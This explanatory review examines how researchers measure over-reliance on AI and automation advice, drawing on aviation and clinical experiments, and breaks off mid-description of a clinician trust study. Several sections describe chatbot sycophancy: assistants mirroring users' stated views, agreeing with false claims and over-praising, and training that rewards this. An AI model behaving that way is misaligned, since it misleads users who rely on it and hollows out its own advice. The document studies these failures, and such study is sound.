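# Measuring over-reliance on AI advice, and telling considered trust from trust won by agreement

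## What is over-reliance, and why does an agreeable assistant complicate it?

Over-reliance on AI advice means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its quality warrants. Researchers first studied the problem with autopilots and alarms, then with diagnostic software in hospitals, and now with chatbots. Most of their methods assume that the advice does not depend on what the person already thinks. A chatbot's advice often does, because the person's opinion is part of the input and many chatbots tend to agree with it.

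Suppose two homeowners, Ruth and Daniel, each have an old boiler that has broken down, and they ask the same chatbot whether to repair or replace it. Ruth has already asked it about twenty questions about household repairs and checked its answers against what the tradesman later found. It was right on seventeen. She describes the fault without hinting which option she prefers, and when the chatbot recommends replacing the boiler, she does. Daniel has never checked the chatbot's answers. He writes that he is fairly sure a new boiler makes sense. The chatbot calls this a sound decision and adds four reasons, so he cancels the engineer he had booked for a second opinion and orders the boiler.

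Anyone who watched only their behaviour would record that Ruth and Daniel each asked a question, received advice and followed it. Both did well if replacement was the right choice, and both followed bad advice if a cheap repair would have been enough. But Ruth has some grounds for following the answer, while Daniel has mostly his own opinion, which the assistant repeated to him with reasons added. Can any measurement distinguish the two cases?

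### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, and later work has kept the distinction. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, in which someone lets advice wholly or partly determine their decision. Lee and See connected the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

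Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A person may also think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, a driver who distrusts a navigation app on country lanes, but has no map, still relies on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add more ordinary motives, such as saving time, cutting workload or wanting to see what the system can do.

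So a trust questionnaire and a count of how often people follow advice cannot substitute for each other. In their review of 22 experiments on the subject, Raees and Papangelis also describe a person who, much like Daniel, puts high trust in a system because it aligns with them, without having assessed its advice. If the system happens to be accurate, that person's reliance will look fine.

### Too much, too little, and matched to capability

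Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced terms for how reliance on automation goes wrong. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or biases their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, and when danger is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. *Abuse* is automation that designers and managers impose without regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have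 helped them.

Lee and See say that avoiding both failures depends partly on *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also consider resolution, which is whether trust changes as much as capability does, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. Ruth's tally supports trusting the chatbot on household repairs, but it is no evidence about pensions, and it may become outdated when the company behind the chatbot updates the model.

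The definitions are a little sharper for advice than for an autopilot. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. They stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling. One of their examples is a group of lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong, which requires some ability to tell the difference.

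Researchers can disagree about that last requirement. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100, and a person who would be right on 70 alone cannot tell the adviser's good answers from its bad ones. This person does best by following all 100 answers. A researcher who counts each piece of wrong advice followed will record ten cases of over-reliance, while one who asks whether the person relied more than the adviser's quality warranted will record none. Raees and Papangelis take the stricter view that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it. The looser view seems fairer to the user, who could not have done better. Both are defensible, but a reported rate of over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing which view the researcher took.

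### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. Researchers have measured different behaviours under this name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in personal conflicts, support for the user's political views, and failure to question how the user frames a problem.

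Agreement with a stated claim is the easiest to define. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call agreement genuine when the model's answer matches a user's claim that is true, and sycophantic when it matches a claim that is false. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic only if the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. Otherwise, the 5 could be an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

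The team then looked for the directions in Qwen3-30B's internal activity that correspond to each kind of agreement. In the early layers the two directions almost coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Pushing the model's activity along the sycophantic direction produced more sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement largely unchanged. So the two kinds of agreement differ inside the model, at least on simple sums and facts, even though both can produce the same sentence. Users see only that sentence, and an observer of Ruth and Daniel is in much the same position.

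Affirmation of a person's actions or interpretations is harder to score, because there may be no fact to get wrong. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes a student who writes that one failed exam has ruined their whole future, and an assistant that replies that this is probably true. The reply lacks perspective, but it can't be checked against an answer key.

An assistant can also flatter someone while disagreeing with them, so praise needs to be considered separately from agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat praise as excessive when it exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability justify. It would be absurd to congratulate a mathematics professor for solving 5 + 5, though kind to congratulate a small child. By their measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praised in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning and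 0.3% on chemistry. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is hardest to detect in areas such as ethical judgments and life choices, which have no benchmark for a correct answer. If both are right, flattery is most common in the areas where the usual measures of over-reliance work worst.

Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In a 2026 survey by Ye and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophantic Praise*, experts widely recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disputed many other behaviours. An assistant should agree with a user who is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judge whether the user's claim deserves support before they judge the reply, and count only *inappropriate* agreement as sycophancy.

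The part of sycophancy that matters most for studying reliance is *mirroring*, where advice shifts towards the view the user has expressed. The test is whether the advice would have changed if the user had leaned the other way. This is separate from the arithmetic definition above, because a mirrored answer can be true. Daniel's boiler may well have been beyond repair, but if the chatbot would have praised a plan to repair it just as warmly, its agreement gave him no evidence either way.

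The user doesn't have to state an opinion, either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the wording of a question can reveal one, as when somebody asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. Background information can also have an effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's question and compared the replies with those to the question alone. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Ruth was careful to hide her preference, but that would protect her less if the chatbot remembered her earlier conversations.

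### How training can produce it

To train a chatbot, a company has it write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Many of the scores come from a *reward model*, a second program trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. If the people comparing answers tend to favour those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score such answers higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light optimisation, training then makes agreement with false beliefs more common whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When they tested public reward models on questions that contained a user's mistake, agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, and began withdrawing it three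 days later. The update's training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

Human approval is only part of the explanation, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons and found only a weak preference for validation. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference arose where agreement was appropriate. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result, since a model can learn from many cases of deserved agreement to agree in general, and optimisation can amplify a small preference. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy that involves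 no human rater. When an AI judge graded answers for qualities such as supportiveness, some of its grading rules rewarded validating the user's views, and a small model trained on those grades became slightly more sycophantic.

### Considered and induced reliance

Ruth shows *considered reliance*, which responds to evidence of the adviser's quality and would survive learning how the advice was produced. She would follow the chatbot less if it began to get boilers wrong, but learning how it arrived at its answer would give her no reason to change her mind. Daniel shows *induced reliance*, which exists because the assistant mirrored the user and would be weaker without that mirroring. If the reply had favoured a repair, he would have kept his appointment with the engineer. These are working labels. No validated questionnaire measures either kind of reliance, and what would count as a test of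 considered reliance is a separate question.

Neither label fits someone who follows advice because the shop closes in ten minutes, and many people will have mixed reasons. Even Ruth's tally depends on how she collected it. If she had revealed her own guesses in those twenty earlier questions, some of the chatbot's seventeen successes would have come from agreeing with her.

Older theory partly supports the distinction. Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Ruth has information about performance. Daniel has none of the three, and the process is what he would need to know about. Lee and See also hold that people form trust by analysis, by analogy with familiar categories, and by feeling, and that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. In their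 account, emotion often guides people sensibly when they lack the time or knowledge to calculate, so the distinction between considered and induced reliance is not the same as the one between analysis and feeling. Daniel's reliance is suspect because of where his good feeling about the answer came from.

In their review, Lee and See observed that trust between people is symmetrical, in that each party is aware of the other's behaviour and intentions, and a person may act in a trustworthy way to win a favourable response. They saw no such symmetry between a person and a machine. That was a fair description of an autopilot or a pressure gauge, whose reading doesn't depend on what the operator believes or hopes. It fits less well for a chatbot whose training rewarded the answers people liked and whose input includes the user's opinion.

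## How did aviation research measure over-reliance?

Aviation researchers measured over-reliance by letting an automated aid work well for a while, then making it fail at a chosen moment and counting the people who didn't notice. Because the researchers caused the failure themselves, they knew the right response. Studies of diagnostic software in medicine use the same method.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the two errors that such a failure can produce. In an *omission error*, the aid fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, although other instruments show it. In a *commission error*, the aid recommends something wrong and the person does it, either without checking the other instruments or despite what they show. Mosier and Skitka called both errors *automation bias*.

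### Students with gauges they knew to be reliable

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for needles entering a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. At the end, everyone in this half still remembered that the gauges were accurate, so they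 knew which to follow when the aid and a gauge disagreed.

The flights contained 100 scored events. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on six that needed one, and a wrong instruction on the remaining six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

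| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the two rows above it from the total that Skitka reports.)

As the bottom row shows, the students did better with the aid than without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. If the aid had got worse and the students had behaved the same way, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. So even an error rate of 65% on wrong instructions doesn't show that the students would have been wiser to switch the aid off.

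The students underestimated the aid's reliability, yet they followed instructions that their own gauges contradicted. They put its reliability at about 81% for flagging events and 82% for giving correct instructions, when it was 94% for both. On a questionnaire, they would have appeared slightly distrustful, but their errors showed over-reliance, which is why Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters here. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

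Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Telling students that they *must* check every instruction didn't reliably help either. Explaining beforehand that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and describing the two errors, did reduce commission errors. Students with this training made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They still followed wrong instructions more than 40% of the time, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

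### Pilots and the false fire warning

Professionals might do better than students in a cubicle, who have little training and little at stake. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported on pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators besides the alerting display could reveal an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting display gave a false warning of an engine fire.

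Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdowns are therefore hard to defend as a reasonable precaution, since the pilots broke a rule they themselves endorsed.

When pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Interviews alone could therefore have produced an account of a careful decision based on several sources. This may be the study's most useful finding for designing a measurement, because people's reports of their own checking can't replace a record of what they looked at.

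Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the team found this pattern only by searching the data afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

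### Attention, alarms and silence

Both experiments kept people busy with other tasks, which matters a great deal. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute simulated sessions. Participants handled tracking and fuel management while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at a high or low level, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

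After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this *complacency*, a term researchers now use for insufficient monitoring or cross-checking of a machine. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied. If complacency came from believing too firmly in the machine, it should have appeared there too. The result fits better with people moving their attention to whatever seems to need it.

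Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made attention central to their review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also wrote, correctly, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka's students show that the right explanation can reduce one of its two forms.

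The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to a warning system. He called acting on a warning *compliance*, and taking no precautions while the system indicates that all is well *reliance*. His "reliance" is narrower than the usual sense of letting advice determine a decision. For example, someone complies with a smoke detector by evacuating the building whenever it sounds, and relies on it by going to sleep because it is quiet.

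Under this distinction, false alarms should mainly teach people to ignore warnings, while missed dangers should teach them to look around when there is no warning. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic with the help of an alert while performing a tracking task. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved. Researchers still dispute whether obeying alarms and relying on their absence are fully independent habits, but a single rate of over-reliance can easily hide the fact that someone obeys every alarm and also keeps careful watch when there is none.

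### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Their objection was partly about blame, but also about whether a missed failure is evidence of complacency. Nobody can look at everything at once, so if failures are rare, a sensible operator will check for them rarely and will sometimes miss one while looking elsewhere.

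The timings in Skitka's experiment show how strong this objection is. A needle stayed in the red zone for at most ten seconds, and the eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in total. Without the aid, students had more than 70 gauge events to find, so a glance at a random moment had up to about a one-in-five chance of catching one. With the aid, only four gauge events came without a prompt. These lasted at most 40 seconds in total, so a glance while the aid was silent had about a one-in-100 chance of catching one. Each glance also took attention away from the joystick task, so students with the aid had a reason to look less often. Some of the gap between 41% and 3% would therefore appear even if students had monitored the gauges ideally.

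Commission errors are harder to excuse this way. A wrong instruction showed the student exactly where and when to look. About one instruction in 16 was wrong, and the students estimated that nearly one in five were.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) made a related complaint that the word "over-reliance" encourages misunderstanding of why people make mistakes with computer support. An organisation that diagnoses over-reliance tends to order more training or new procedures, which don't address every cause of these mistakes.

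One such cause is that the evidence never reaches the person in a noticeable form. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator at Delft and told them they were there to judge its realism. Each pilot met a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once on autopilot and once flying by hand. They noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds in both conditions. They took an average of 78 seconds to notice the ice on autopilot and 70 by hand, a difference just short of statistical significance. On autopilot, eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall.

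Complacency alone doesn't explain why eight of the 20 pilots using the autopilot noticed the ice only at the stall. Two pilots flying by hand also noticed nothing until then, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without realising it. The autopilot's corrections moved the control column, which pilots could feel if they were holding it. Two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column detected the ice only at the stall, compared with six of the seven without. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more vigilant ones may have been the ones holding on. Still, counting only missed failures would have made this look like a problem with the pilots' trust, when part of the problem was that they had to be holding the column to feel the corrections.

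### Counting checks instead of misses

If a miss can't prove complacency, researchers need to observe the checking directly and compare it with what an ideal monitor would do. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, a group in Berlin, built a task for this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They gave 23 engineering students a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for fixing it. Each reading that could confirm a diagnosis was hidden until a student clicked on it, and it disappeared again after ten seconds, so the log file recorded everything each student looked at.

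For each diagnosis, the team worked out which readings a person would need to verify it. The verification score is the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering the repair. Suppose the aid diagnoses a leaking valve, and confirming this takes four readings. A student who opens three of them scores 0.75, and one who orders the repair without opening any scores 0.

The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, and over these the students' checking scores averaged about 0.6. It failed to raise an alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. On that last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the misdiagnosis had averaged 0.89 on the first nine faults, and those who missed it had averaged 0.49. This difference was already visible while the aid was right every time. Counting errors can't separate careful users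 from careless ones until the aid makes a mistake, which is why checking behaviour is also a candidate test for chatbot users.

Bahner and colleagues used the same task to test the effect of experiencing the aid's failures. During training, about half the students met two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might happen. Afterwards, those who had experienced the failures opened more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14. At the first missed alarm in the test, 18% of them overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. By the second missed alarm, the others had caught up, with 22% overlooking the fault. But the experience had no effect on how thoroughly students verified diagnoses or how many followed the wrong one. They had learned only to distrust the absence of an alarm, much as Meyer's distinction would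 suggest.

A fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to prove the diagnosis false, so skipped checks don't explain every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran further experiments with a version of the task and concluded that people can make a commission error by skipping some of the checks, by seeing the contradictory evidence and deciding to trust the aid anyway, or by looking at the evidence without taking it in. A click log detects only skipped checks, so a student who opened all four readings without taking them in would count as having checked fully.

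This benchmark also differs from the one needed to answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. A score of 1 means complete verification, which is the best policy only if checking takes little effort or a wrong repair does great harm. The students had two other tasks to keep up with and an aid that had just been right nine times in a row, so 0.6 may have been a sensible compromise. To find out, researchers would have to quantify the effort of each check and the harm from each error.

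*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they were growing complacent. More surprisingly, the best pattern of checking in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the simple argument that reliable machines should be checked less often, and it suggests that whether an operator is judged complacent can depend heavily on how the researcher sets the penalties.

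### The aid did not know what the pilot thought

Despite these disputes, aviation researchers had an easier task in one respect, because the aids' output did not depend on the pilot's opinion. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes cockpit aids as processing data from the outside environment and displaying the result. In the experiments, the researchers scripted the aid's mistakes in advance, so the false fire warning appeared in the same form to a pilot who already suspected a fire and to one who thought the engine was fine.

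The results were much easier to interpret because pilots could not influence the warnings. When a warning matched what a pilot already believed, the match was some evidence for that belief, since the warning would have been the same if the pilot had believed something else. When a pilot followed a false warning, the researchers could attribute the error to how the pilot used the aid.

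## How do clinical studies measure it?

Medical researchers plant errors much as aviation researchers did. They give a clinician a scan or case description with a recommendation they know is wrong. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites it as evidence that the bias occurs with clinical decision support. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases.

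More recent figures are often far higher, partly because researchers now use several designs that measure different quantities. Some researchers compare clinicians' accuracy on cases with correct advice and cases with incorrect advice. Others ask clinicians for a diagnosis before and after they see the advice, then count the changes for the worse. A few randomly assign clinicians to sound or faulty advice and compare the groups.

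### Accuracy under right and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from a new AI product but was actually set by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the tool some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

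| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. The very experienced readers had been practising for more than 15 years on average. The three groups did almost equally well when the tool's suggestions were right, so experience made a clear difference only when the tool was wrong. Even then, the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

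Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. It is hard to know how much of this difference the wrong suggestions caused, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If these readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40. If they would have managed only 40%, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. Both calculations assume that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

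Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a tool in clinical use would make, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The 19.8% counts only images with wrong suggestions, so the high error rate doesn't directly inflate it. Readers who often see a tool err have more reason to doubt it, so rarer errors might mislead a larger share of them. But the error rate greatly affects the total harm. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of all images correctly. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong once in 50 images, they would rate about 78.5% correctly. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many extra mistakes to expect.

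An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez summarises, includes an unaided comparison, which the earlier experiment lacked. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The additional misses were omission errors. The sample was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

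Unaided cases are of little use if there are too few of them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four children's records, two of them with a tool that highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Overall accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong, but the reported percentages imply that they made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion.

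### A diagnosis before and after the advice

If a clinician commits to a diagnosis before the advice appears, researchers can see whether the advice changed it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a pool of 21, and judged whether each showed any pathology. They answered first unaided, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

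This AI was a real system that had done well on laboratory images but got only 12 of these 21 examinations right. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points between their first and last answers when the AI was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis more often than radiographers did, 32.7% of the time compared with 19.3%.

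The 4.8-point loss is small compared with the mammography results, and it doesn't isolate the AI's influence. The first answers were about single images and the last ones about whole examinations, so accuracy could have changed even without the AI. The team also asked for a judgment on the whole examination just before revealing the AI's diagnosis. Those answers would have been a better baseline, but the team left them out of the analysis. Participants' first answers to a yes-or-no question were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and many participants were viewing the X-rays on their phones.

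In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study and reported the results more clearly. They asked 223 dermatologists, with about 15 years' experience on average, to judge 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each initial judgment, the dermatologists saw an AI recommendation next to the slider and could revise their answer. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images. The 5,352 decisions divide as follows.

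| First judgment | AI advice | Cases | Final judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 543 |

The dermatologists hardly used the advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following every recommendation would have raised it to 79%. Ignoring good advice therefore reduced their accuracy much more than following bad advice did.

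Some of this stubbornness comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted a judgment as right only if the slider was clearly on the correct side of the middle. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken much of the advice, but the answer still counted as wrong.

The table also shows that final answers alone can be misleading. If the team had recorded only those, as in the mammography experiment, they would have found 70.5% accuracy with right advice and 43.9% with wrong advice, a gap of nearly 27 points that looks like serious over-reliance. But the dermatologists' first judgments were right on 67.3% of the images that later came with right advice and 51.0% of those that later came with wrong advice, so about 16 points of the gap existed before anyone had seen a recommendation. The researchers had picked the images for wrong advice at random, and these turned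 out to be harder. Of the 625 wrong final judgments after wrong advice, 543 were cases where the dermatologist had been wrong from the start.

The mammography images would have to be very uneven to explain a fall from 80% to 20%, so this doesn't mean that most of the effect is an illusion. But without first judgments, we can't work out how much to subtract.

Percentages from before-and-after studies also depend on the denominator. The 82 changes for the worse are 14% of the cases where a correct initial judgment was followed by wrong advice, but 1.5% of all cases. The older figure of 6% is hard to compare with either percentage without knowing how often that system was wrong.

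### Random assignment to sound or faulty advice

Another way to deal with uneven cases is to give everyone the same ones and vary only the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and put errors into three of the other group's six.

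Three doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it. Half of the faulty group's recommendations were sound, and only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, a 14-point average loss means a loss of about 28 points on the other three. If they also did no harm to doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT, the loss on those three cases among doctors who did was about 40 points.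 This rough estimate is closer to the mammography experiment's result than the 14-point average is.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the difference again combines benefit from sound advice with harm from faulty advice. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues hints that the benefit may be small. Sánchez reports that it gave 50 doctors complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. If sound advice added as little in Pakistan, nearly all of the 14 points would be harm, but the two trials used different cases and different models. The Pakistan trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, since every participant had taken it.

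A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings averaged the assessments of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group. The doctors may have examined poorly rated recommendations more carefully, or they may have just followed the traffic light, which would still be reliance on AI. A test with some misleading lights could distinguish these explanations.

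Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that accuracy suffered to a similar extent either way. Some of what these studies measure may therefore be how people treat any advice when they are unsure, which would make "automation bias" a misleading name for it.

### Trusted less and accepted anyway

Clinicians seem to vary a lot in how they use advice, and a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine doctors shows why asking them how much they trust it isn't enough. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave each participant 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each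 one, then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after rating it, and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

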